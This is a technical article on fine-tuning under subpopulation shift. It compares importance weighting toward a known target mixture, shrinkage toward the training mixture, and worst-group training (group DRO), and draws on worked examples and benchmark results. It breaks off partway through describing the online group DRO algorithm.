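# Weighting Fine-Tuning Data Toward a Known Target or Training for the Worst Group

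## Group proportions and the two training objectives

Developers often train a model on data whose make-up differs from that of the data it will be used on. For example, a clinic might use a classifier to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Spanish messages make up 5% of the training examples and English messages the rest, but the clinic expects 30% of its messages to be in Spanish once it opens a second site. If the classifier gets 4% of English messages and 24% of Spanish messages wrong, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5% on the training proportions and 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 24% = 10% on the new ones. The overall rate doubles even though the error rate for each language stays the same.

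The clinic would probably build such a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on the clinic's own smaller set of labelled messages. Fine-tuning may adjust all of the model's parameters or very few. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, update 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of their model.

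The clinic can deal with the mismatch during fine-tuning in two common ways. It can weight its examples so that Spanish messages count for 30% of the training loss, or it can ignore the forecast and train for whichever language the classifier handles worst.

### Groups, mixtures and risk

A group, or subpopulation, is a labelled subset of the data. In the clinic, language alone defines the groups. Researchers more often divide the data by both class (the answer the model should give) and some other attribute. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) treats each combination of the two as a group, which would give the clinic four: urgent Spanish, routine Spanish, urgent English and routine English messages. This finer division reveals failures that are hidden when results are averaged over larger groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues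 (2020) point out in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets, that a filter for toxic comments could be equally accurate on comments about two demographic groups while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

Number the groups from 1 to $m$, and let $P_g$ stand for the distribution of examples within group $g$. The training mixture $p$ lists each group's share of the training data, and the target mixture $t$ lists the shares expected in use. Then

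$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g p_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{target}} = \sum_g t_g P_g.$$

Subpopulation shift occurs when $p$ and $t$ differ but every $P_g$ stays the same. Kim and colleagues simulate it by changing only the group proportions. In training, two groups make up 45% of the data each and the other two make up 5% each. In testing, all four make up 25% each.

This assumption seldom holds exactly in real deployments. If the clinic's second site serves older patients, its Spanish messages may describe different complaints. In that case $P_g$ itself has changed, and adjusting the group shares won't correct for it. Dividing the groups more finely, by age as well as language, can restore the assumption if the training data contain enough examples from each subgroup.

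Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $R_g(\theta)$ for its risk on group $g$, meaning its expected loss on an example from $P_g$. For any mixture $q$, the overall risk is

$$R_q(\theta) = \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta).$$

So the $m$ group risks determine the model's risk under every possible mixture. The clinic calculation used this formula with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Training uses a smoother loss and estimates each $R_g$ by the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples from group $g$.

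### Three objectives

| Objective | Quantity to minimise over $\theta$ | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $\sum_g p_g R_g(\theta)$ | Nothing about groups, if use will resemble training |
| Target weighting | $\sum_g t_g R_g(\theta)$ | The group of each training example, and the target shares |
| Worst-group training | $\max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta)$ | The group of each training example |

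Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), averages the loss over all $n$ training examples. That average equals the sum of the group averages, each multiplied by the group's share of the data, $n_g/n$. ERM therefore also weights the groups, using whatever shares the data collection produced.

Target weighting replaces those shares with the ones the developer expects by multiplying each example's loss by a weight. A common special case, group balancing, sets every target share to $1/m$. Group balancing still optimises for one particular mixture, just as the clinic's 30% does, so it isn't a way of avoiding a forecast.

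Worst-group training is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sets it out for large neural networks. A robust method guards against an uncertainty set, which is a collection of possible target distributions. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the training groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group, and a mixture made up entirely of that group reaches it. The maximum over infinitely many mixtures therefore equals the maximum over the $m$ groups. Target weighting has an uncertainty set with one member, the known target distribution.

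Sagawa and colleagues chose mixtures of known groups as a compromise. A broader set, such as all distributions within some distance of the training data, protects against more kinds of change but can train the model for implausible cases. The mixtures keep the cases realistic, but the groups have to be named beforehand. The model needs the group labels only during training. In use, it receives only the input, and one set of parameters has to serve every group.

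Three invented versions of the clinic's classifier show how the objectives part ways.

| Version | English error | Spanish error | Error at 5% Spanish | Error at 30% Spanish | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 24% | **5.0%** | 10.0% | 24% |
| B | 5% | 16% | 5.6% | **8.3%** | 16% |
| C | 11% | 12% | 11.1% | 11.3% | **12%** |

Ordinary training selects A, target weighting selects B and worst-group training selects C. If the forecast of 30% is right, C does worse than the uncorrected A, but C's error stays at or below 12% for any mixture of the two languages. B is the best of the three when Spanish messages make up between about 11% and 60% of the traffic, and C is best only above 60%. A forecast can therefore be quite inaccurate and still lead the clinic to the right version, though how inaccurate depends entirely on the numbers in the table.

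The disagreement arises because different parameters are best for different groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) show in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* that if the same predictor is best for both groups, it minimises the risk under every mixture, so reweighting can correct nothing. They also take the intuitive view that weighting suits a developer who knows the target shares, for example from a census or a policy decision, and the robust objective suits one who doesn't.

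Some papers settle that choice. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the subpopulation-shift problem with a maximum over target mixtures, so success means doing well on the worst group. Koh and colleagues likewise say the usual aim is to minimise the largest error over the groups. Asiaee and Aryan address the same kind of shift but aim for the lowest average risk on one known target. A model can meet one of these goals while failing the other, as B and C do.

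### Other kinds of shift

Label shift is the special case of subpopulation shift in which the groups are the classes. The class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same.

Neither target weighting nor worst-group training covers a group that is missing from the training data. Target weighting has no loss to multiply for that group, and worst-group training takes the maximum only over groups in the data. Koh and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, domain generalisation, with examples such as a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. Yang and colleagues count it as a kind of subpopulation shift, which they call attribute generalisation. To create it in one of their datasets,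 they remove from training every pairing of class and attribute with fewer than 75 images. In practice, the distinction between missing and present groups is not sharp. Both formulas can include a group with five training examples, but the average of five losses is a poor estimate of $R_g$.

### Three measures of accuracy

Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data, unless another mixture is specified. Balanced accuracy over groups is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them.

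Suppose three groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training data, and a model scores 96%, 88% and 60% on them. Its average accuracy is 93%, its balanced accuracy is about 81% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. A second model scores 94%, 88% and 80% on the same groups. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would keep the first model, because the second averages 92.4%, even though the second has higher balanced accuracy (about 87%) and worst-group accuracy (80%).

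The names of these metrics vary between papers. Yang and colleagues call the mean over groups "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for the mean over classes, which can hide a failing group inside a class that does well overall. Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few test examples, so it can vary widely between training runs. For this reason, Koh and colleagues average over five runs for their comment data, rather than the three they use for most of their datasets.

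### Four benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from four classification datasets that researchers still use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, includes experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
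| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 4: bird type × background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 4: hair × gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | 6: relation × negation | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 16, overlapping: toxicity × identity mentioned | 269,038 | Toxic, other religions (520 of 133,782 test comments) |

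Each pairs the answer with an attribute that predicts it in most of the training data but has no real bearing on it, a relationship known as a spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to have one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that ignored the bird and read only the background would get 95% of these pictures right, and every one of the 56 wrong. (Idrissi and colleagues' table of group counts attaches the Waterbirds figures to the wrong labels, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water.)

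CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set have blond hair, so a model can use gender to predict hair color instead of using the hair itself. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one.

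CivilComments fits the notation less well. Each of its 16 groups pairs a label, toxic or non-toxic, with a mention of one of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A comment can mention several identities or none, so the groups overlap and omit some comments, and their shares do not sum to one. Idrissi and colleagues therefore train group DRO on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. The smallest of these has 12,731 comments. Dataset sizes also differ between papers. Yang and colleagues list 148,304 training examples, apparently because they count a comment once for each identity it mentions and drop comments that mention none.

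*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that only Waterbirds has a test set whose proportions differ substantially from those in training. Its test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, and Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the training shares when they report an average. The other three datasets have roughly the same mixture in training and testing, so the only shift comes from reporting the worst group's score. None of the four supplies a forecast like the clinic's 30%. The standard scores therefore measure what worst-group training optimizes, while target weighting usually appears as group balancing, which aims at a mixture that nobody has predicted.

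## Weighting the data to match a known target

If the clinic trusts its forecast that 30% of messages will be in Spanish, it could collect new training data in that proportion. This is usually too expensive, so the clinic instead weights its existing data so that the weighted average loss on the old messages estimates the average loss on future ones.

### Deriving the weights

Let $z$ stand for a labelled example and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the model's loss on it. The developer wants the expected loss under the target distribution but has examples only from the training distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\text{train}}(z)$ turns one expectation into the other:

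$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(\theta; z)] = \sum_z P_{\text{train}}(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(z)}{P_{\text{train}}(z)}\,\ell(\theta; z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[r(z)\,\ell(\theta; z)], \qquad r(z) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(z)}{P_{\text{train}}(z)}.$$

The ratio $r(z)$ is the importance weight. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used this identity to fit models to data such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs are distributed differently from those in the whole population.

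In general $r(z)$ is hard to compute, because it requires the probability of each particular message under both distributions. Subpopulation shift removes the difficulty. An example $z$ from group $g$ has probability $t_g P_g(z)$ under the target and $p_g P_g(z)$ in training. The unknown $P_g(z)$ cancels, which leaves one weight per group:

$$w_g = \frac{t_g}{p_g}.$$

For the clinic, each Spanish message gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each English message a weight of 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. Among 1,000 training messages, the 50 Spanish ones then count as 300 and the 950 English ones as 700.

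The derivation assumes that every target group occurs in training, since $p_g$ can't be zero, and that the data within each group stays the same. If the data within a group changes, $P_g(z)$ doesn't cancel, and the correct weight differs from message to message. The clinic would then have to estimate how much more likely each message is at the new site, which is far harder than counting languages. The derivation also assumes that the target shares are known, although the developer often has to estimate them.

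Even correct weights aren't always worth using. Shimodaira studied covariate shift, which includes the clinic's problem because the text of a message shows its language and the right label for that text doesn't depend on how many other messages are Spanish. If the model is too simple to represent the true relationship between inputs and answers, the best weight in a large sample is the density ratio. Such a model will make some errors, and the weights shift them to where they add least to the loss on the target data. If the model can represent the true relationship, the best weights in a large sample are uniform, as in ordinary training. For samples of moderate size, the best weights fall between these two, and Shimodaira proposed choosing them by estimating the expected loss.

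### Weighting the loss or the sample

A developer can apply $w_g$ by drawing training examples as they come and multiplying each loss by its weight, or by leaving the loss alone and sampling so that a share $t_g$ of the draws comes from group $g$. Both give the same expected gradient, since $\sum_g p_g (t_g/p_g)\nabla R_g = \sum_g t_g \nabla R_g$, but individual training steps differ because networks usually train on small batches. In a batch of 32 messages drawn as they come, the clinic would find 1.6 Spanish messages on average, and about one batch in five would contain none. When a Spanish message appeared, its loss would be multiplied by six. With weighted sampling, a batch would contain about ten Spanish messages, each counting once. This makes the steps more even, but the clinic still has only 50 Spanish messages, and the model sees each of them about eight times as often as an English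 one.

Subsampling avoids the repetition by discarding data from the larger groups. To reach 30% Spanish, the clinic would keep all 50 Spanish messages and only 117 of the 950 English ones. Training is faster, but the model learns nothing from the 833 discarded messages.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate how much this loss of data raises a linear classifier's error. They assume two classes whose features follow bell curves around different centres, a squared loss, and a fixed ratio of features to training examples. In one of their settings, the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples. Their formulas give an error rate of 5.5% on each class when the weight is chosen to equalise the two classes' errors, and 9.1% on each class when the larger class is instead subsampled to the size of the smaller. The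 gap disappears when examples vastly outnumber features, because the discarded data would have added little.

### Effective sample size

The importance-weighting identity makes the weighted loss unbiased, which means that its average over many possible training sets equals the target loss. But a developer has only one training set, and large weights make the result depend heavily on which few minority examples happened to be in it.

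Survey statisticians measure this cost by the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces to Kish's work of 1965:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula comes from comparing two averages. A weighted mean of $n$ independent values, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$. An unweighted mean of $m$ such values has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two variances are equal when $m = n_{\text{eff}}$. This result requires weights fixed in advance and the same variance for every value, as shown by the proof in *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weights.

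In a large sample, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches the squared mean of the weights divided by their mean square, a limit that *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) derives for survey weights. Group weights $t_g/p_g$ average to 1, and their mean square is $\sum_g p_g (t_g/p_g)^2$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_g t_g^2/p_g}.$$

With 500 examples, a minority share of 0.05 and a target share of 0.5, the sum is 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95 ≈ 5.26, so the weighted examples carry as much information about the target average as 95 examples drawn from the target. The 25 minority examples, each with a weight of 10, account for nearly all of the drop from 500 to 95.

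| Training data | Target | Examples | Effective sample size | Examples left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share 5% | Minority share 50% | 500 | 95 | 50 |
| Clinic, 5% Spanish | 30% Spanish | 500 | 216 | 83 |
| Waterbirds | Four equal groups | 4,795 | 652 | 224 |

Weighting to the clinic's forecast lowers the effective sample size much less than group balancing would. Splitting a group into finer ones can lower the effective sample size further, but never raise it. A developer who divides messages by age as well as language, to guard against changes within each language, may therefore lose precision.

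Effective sample size describes how well the data estimate one average. Fitting a model is more demanding because the same data must determine many parameters. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) examine how effective sample size relates to model fitting when the weights depend on the input features. They recommend reducing the number of features before weighting because this can raise the effective sample size. Group weights depend only on the group counts, so dropping features would leave the effective sample size at 95, but it would still help because the model would have fewer parameters to estimate.

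### The best weights in a finite sample

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work out the best weights for a linear regression with two groups. The outcome is

$$y = a_g + x'\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ holds $d$ independent standard normal features, $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the groups differ only in their intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$. The fitted model doesn't receive the group as an input, so it has to use one intercept for both.

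The minority group makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the target. The developer chooses a share $p$ and gives each minority example the weight $p/p_{\text{tr}}$ and every other example the weight $(1-p)/(1-p_{\text{tr}})$. Setting $p = p_{\text{tr}}$ gives ordinary training, and setting $p = p_{\text{te}}$ gives full target weighting. The developer wants the $p$ with the lowest expected squared error on the target.

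Write $\Delta = a_1 - a_0$ for the gap between the intercepts. In a large sample, the fitted intercept is on average $p a_1 + (1-p) a_0$. It misses the minority's intercept by $(1-p)\Delta$ and the majority's by $p\Delta$. Squaring these misses, averaging them with the target shares and simplifying gives the bias term:

$$B = \Delta^2\left[(p - p_{\text{te}})^2 + p_{\text{te}}(1-p_{\text{te}})\right].$$

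No choice of weights removes the $p_{\text{te}}(1-p_{\text{te}})$ part, the price of using one intercept for two groups. The rest vanishes at $p = p_{\text{te}}$.

The variance term measures how much the $d+1$ fitted coefficients would change from one training set to another:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\left[1 + \frac{(p - p_{\text{tr}})^2}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\right].$$

The bracket is the sum in the effective sample size, rewritten with $p$ as the target share, so $V$ equals $\sigma^2(d+1)/n_{\text{eff}}$. $V$ is smallest at $p = p_{\text{tr}}$, where all weights are equal, and grows with $(p - p_{\text{tr}})^2$.

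The total is therefore a sum of two parabolas in $p$, one centred on the target share and one on the training share. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\, p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{d+1}{n\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The best share is a weighted average of the shares in the target and training mixtures, and a larger $\eta$ moves it closer to the training share. More noise, more features and a smaller minority increase $\eta$. More data or a wider gap between the groups reduces it. With no gap, $\eta$ is infinite and ordinary training is best, which agrees with Shimodaira's result for a model that can represent the truth.

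With $p_{\text{tr}} = 0.05$, $p_{\text{te}} = 0.5$, 51 coefficients, and a noise variance and intercept gap both equal to 1, training on 500 examples gives $\eta$ = 51/(500 × 0.0475) ≈ 2.15 and $p^*$ ≈ 0.19. Each minority example should therefore have a weight of about 3.9 instead of 10. With 5,000 examples, $\eta$ falls to about 0.21 and $p^*$ rises to 0.42. The next table gives $B + V$, the expected squared error beyond the noise, of which 0.25 is unavoidable.

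| Minority share the weights aim for | Error, 500 examples | Error, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (ordinary training) | 0.555 | 0.463 |
| 0.50 (full target weighting) | 0.787 | 0.304 |
| $p^*$ (0.19 and 0.42) | 0.490 | 0.296 |

With 500 examples, full weighting does worse than no weighting, even though the target is known exactly. The two perform equally well at $\eta = 1$, which here takes about 1,070 examples. With 5,000, full weighting is nearly as good as the optimum.

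Holstege and colleagues derive these formulas as approximations for large $n$, and 500 examples is a small sample for 51 coefficients, so the direction of the correction is more reliable than its exact size. The correction also depends on there being a trade-off between fitting one group and fitting the other. A regression that received the group label as an input could fit both intercepts, so there would be no reason to weight the data.

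Even a developer free to collect any data doesn't always do best by matching the target. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves this in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* for the learning of Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to one bit. The proof compares training distributions using the best efficient learning algorithm for each. It assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The result shows only what can happen in principle and doesn't identify a better mixture for the clinic to collect.

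### Learning the weights from held-out data

Nobody knows the equivalent of $a_1 - a_0$ in a neural network, so Holstege and colleagues estimate the best weights. They set aside part of the training data as a validation set and fit the model, starting with full target weights. They measure its loss on the validation set with each example weighted by $t_g/p_g$, and compute how that loss would change if each group's training weight rose slightly and the model were refitted. They adjust the training weights and refit for 100 or 200 rounds, then keep the weights with the lowest validation loss. The exact importance weights still define the loss to minimize, but the training weights can differ from them. Learning the weights is less likely to overfit than fitting the model itself, because there is only one weight per group.

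They test the procedure with last-layer retraining, which keeps a fine-tuned network's features fixed and refits only its final classifier. Refitting a whole network in every round would be expensive, and a large network that can fit all its training data may largely ignore the weights anyway. They fine-tune an image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language model on a two-class version of MultiNLI with 50,000 training pairs, then retrain the last layer with five existing methods:

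- group balancing through a weighted loss
- subsampling the larger groups
- deep feature reweighting, which averages several classifiers fitted to balanced subsamples of the validation data
- group DRO
- Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong, so it needs no group labels for the training set

For each method, they compare the standard weights with learned ones over five runs. The first three methods are designed to improve balanced accuracy over groups, and the other two to improve worst-group accuracy. The table gives the relevant accuracy for each method, in percent, with the standard weights and with the learned ones.

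| Method | Aim | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | Balanced | 90.9 → 92.0 | 90.5 → 90.7 | 84.0 → 84.3 |
| Subsampling | Balanced | 90.9 → 91.7 | 89.1 → 89.2 | 84.1 → 84.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Balanced | 90.6 → 91.0 | 88.3 → 88.3 | 84.3 → 84.7 |
| Group DRO | Worst group | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| Just Train Twice | Worst group | 79.3 → 84.9 | 79.2 → 75.6 | 72.4 → 76.2 |

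Twelve of the 15 comparisons showed gains significant at the 10% level, and eight of those were also significant at the 5% level. The largest gain was 5.61 points, for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. All three comparisons without a significant gain are on CelebA, where Just Train Twice lost 3.7 points. Chance would produce one or two significant results in 15 tests at the 10% level, so it can't account for twelve.

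For a developer with a known target, the first three rows matter most, and they show gains of at most 1.1 points and usually under half a point. Worst-group accuracy changed more. The weighted loss raised it by 2.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 4.0 on MultiNLI, although the learned weights weren't chosen for that purpose. Subsampling lowered it by 4.3 points on CelebA.

The theory predicts the largest benefit when minority groups are small, and Waterbirds, with only 56 waterbirds on land, fits the prediction. When Holstege and colleagues trained on fractions of CelebA, the benefit of learned weights over a standard weighted loss peaked at around 10% of the data and shrank at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to choose weights well.

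### Shrinking toward the training mixture

Asiaee and Aryan reach the same kind of correction for a broader class of models. In the notation used above, with $n_1$ minority and $n_0$ majority training examples, Asiaee and Aryan bound the expected excess risk on the target by

$$C_{\text{bias}}(p - p_{\text{te}})^2 + C_{\text{var}}\left(\frac{p^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{n_0}\right).$$

The bound covers smooth, convex losses with a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. $C_{\text{bias}}$ grows with the square of $G$, which measures how differently the two groups would push the parameters at the target optimum. The second bracket is $1/n_{\text{eff}}$ again. Minimising the bound gives

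$$p^* = (1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{te}} + \gamma\, p_{\text{tr}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{C_{\text{var}}(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)}{C_{\text{bias}} + C_{\text{var}}(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)}.$$

This is the regression formula with $\gamma = \eta/(1+\eta)$. Shrinkage is strong when the minority group is small or when similar models fit the two groups best. In the regression example, $\gamma$ is about 0.68 with 500 examples and 0.18 with 5,000.

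The formula is only a guide, because minimising an upper bound on the risk need not minimise the risk itself, and one step of the proof drops a first-order term that isn't generally zero. Developers also don't know the constants. Asiaee and Aryan mainly recommend trying values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the lowest target-weighted loss in cross-validation. With two groups, this is much simpler than Holstege and colleagues' procedure, since it searches along a single line between the two mixtures.

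In a simulation with 2,000 examples, 50 features and a minority share rising from 10% to 50%, the best $p$ was about 0.30. That value gave an average loss of 0.542, compared with 0.551 for ordinary training and 0.556 for full weighting, but results varied between runs by more than these differences.

They then used two real datasets. In Adult, the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In COMPAS, the task is to predict from criminal defendants' records whether they will reoffend within two years. Asiaee and Aryan subsampled the training data so that women in Adult, or Black defendants in COMPAS, made up 10%, 20% or 30% of it, and tested on an even split. When that share was 10%, shrinkage raised accuracy over ordinary training from 82.8% to 83.1% on Adult and from 65.2% to 66.8% on COMPAS. With boosted decision trees on Adult, ordinary training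 scored 83.5%, full weighting 84.0% and shrinkage 84.2%.

A harsher test cut women to 1% of the Adult training data.

| Training examples | Women among them | Ordinary training | Full weighting | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

Full weighting was the worst choice at every size. Its accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points at 500 examples, compared with 0.5 for shrinkage. But shrinkage never beat ordinary training by more than 0.2 points, and with 200 examples it did slightly worse. Its main benefit in this test was avoiding the damage that full weighting can do.

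### When a fairness method seems to raise accuracy

Asiaee and Aryan developed the correction to examine a claim about fairness. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions to two groups at the same rate. This constraint limits the choice of model, so with unlimited data it can't reduce the best achievable error on the target. Yet adding it sometimes improves accuracy in experiments.

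They argue that the improvement can come from a badly chosen baseline. If women are 5% of the training data and 50% of the target, ordinary training optimises for the wrong mixture. A parity penalty makes the minority's predictions matter more during training, which can act like a crude increase in its weight. The constrained model may then beat an ordinarily trained one on the target because the penalty has partly corrected the mixture. Weighting the data to match the target would correct it directly, without the constraint.

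Their demonstration uses 1,000 Adult records with those shares. Shrinkage without any fairness constraint scored 77.5% on the target, the parity method 76.2%, and ordinary training 74.8%. The parity method was 1.3 points worse than shrinkage alone, although its 1.4-point lead over ordinary training made fairness appear to help. In the milder setting with 10% women, adding the parity penalty to shrinkage lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5%.

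The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is doubtful. In the harsher test above, ordinary training reached 82.3% with the same number of records and only a fifth as many women, so a fall to 74.8% with more women is hard to explain. Even if the figures are wrong, anyone measuring how much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy should first train the unconstrained model on the right mixture of data. If the constraint still lowers accuracy after that correction, that is no argument against it, as Asiaee and Aryan note, because equal treatment may be worth the lost accuracy.

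### When heavier weights are better

Shrinkage reduces the average error on a known target. A developer who cares about the worse of two classes may need to move the weights in the opposite direction. In Stromberg and colleagues' setting, where the groups are the classes, the usual balancing weight on the minority class is the ratio of the class shares, $\pi_-/\pi_+$. Stromberg and colleagues show that the weight that equalises the two error rates, and under a mild assumption minimises the larger one, is

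$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. A heavily weighted example pulls the classifier toward itself, so the training loss on the minority looks better than the loss on new minority examples will be. The extra weight compensates. If there are more than twice as many features as minority examples, no finite weight equalises the errors.

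With a 20% minority and one feature for every five examples, the ratio of class shares is 4 and $\tilde\rho$ is 7. Solving the equations for several weights shows how the two aims diverge.

| Weight on the minority class | Minority error | Majority error | Average on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 9.36% | 1.67% | 5.52% |
| 2 | 6.63% | 2.77% | **4.70%** |
| 4 (ratio of class shares) | 5.65% | 4.09% | 4.87% |
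| 7 ($\tilde\rho$) | **5.51%** | 5.51% | 5.51% |

For a target split evenly between the classes, a weight of 2 beats the nominal 4, as shrinkage would predict. A weight of 7 is best for the worst class, but compared with a weight of 4, it lowers the minority error by only 0.14 points and raises the majority error by 1.42 points. At a weight of 7, the average error is no better than under ordinary training.

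Stromberg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained the last layer of an image network to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA photographs. With only 20 retraining examples, the heavier weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error than weighting by the ratio of class shares. Most of the network's features were irrelevant to the task, so they had to judge how many dimensions to count in the formula. They counted only the three that captured 99% of the variation.

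## Training against the worst group

Stromberg and colleagues' formula gives the weight that protects the worse-performing of two classes, but only for a simple classifier whose data follow known distributions. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training based on which groups currently have high losses, so it doesn't require such a formula.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO minimizes the highest loss over all mixtures of the groups, which is always the loss on the worst group alone. Version B of the clinic's classifier gets 5% of English and 16% of Spanish messages wrong, so its error at a Spanish share $s$ is $5 + 11s$ percent. This is highest at $s = 1$, an inbox entirely in Spanish. The clinic will never see that inbox, but Version B's error on it is an upper bound on its error for every other mixture. When two groups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of the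 two has that same loss, and the best model by this measure often has such a tie.

### Groups or a ball around the training data

Another common uncertainty set is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. The ball contains all distributions whose importance weights $r(z)$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[f(r(z))] \le \delta,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$ and $\delta$ sets the size of the ball. These weights can differ between any two examples, even within one group, so the worst distribution in the ball can concentrate on whichever examples the model finds hardest.

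Some of those examples are hard because their labels are wrong. A closely related set, conditional value at risk (CVaR), contains every distribution that multiplies no example's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. Its worst member is the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 1,000 messages have the wrong label and the model confidently gives the right answer to all of them. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the worst case consists of 50 messages, probably including all 20 mislabelled ones. Wrong labels would then make up 40% of the worst case, compared with 2% of the data. If wrong labels are equally common in both languages, mixtures of groups can't concentrate them this way, because they make up 2% of every mixture.

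Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, ran into the same problem when training language models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews. In their toy example, a model trained for the worst set of sentences gives an ungrammatical sentence as much probability as the valid ones. They defined the worst case over topics instead, which keeps each topic's mix of sentences intact. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) gives a regression example in which the worst-case distribution again picks out examples whose loss is high because of noise.

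For classification, a ball may not change which model is best. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for the error rate. Every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, so the worst distribution puts as much probability on the mistakes as the ball allows. The resulting error depends only on the ordinary error rate. The model with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the ball is so large that the worst-case error reaches 100%. With group mixtures, the worst-case error also depends on which groups the mistakes fall in. The clinic's version C can therefore have a lower worst-case error than version A, even though its error on the training mixture is 11.1% and version A's is 5.0%.

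### The online algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass over all the data before every update. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and update the weights and the model together. Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

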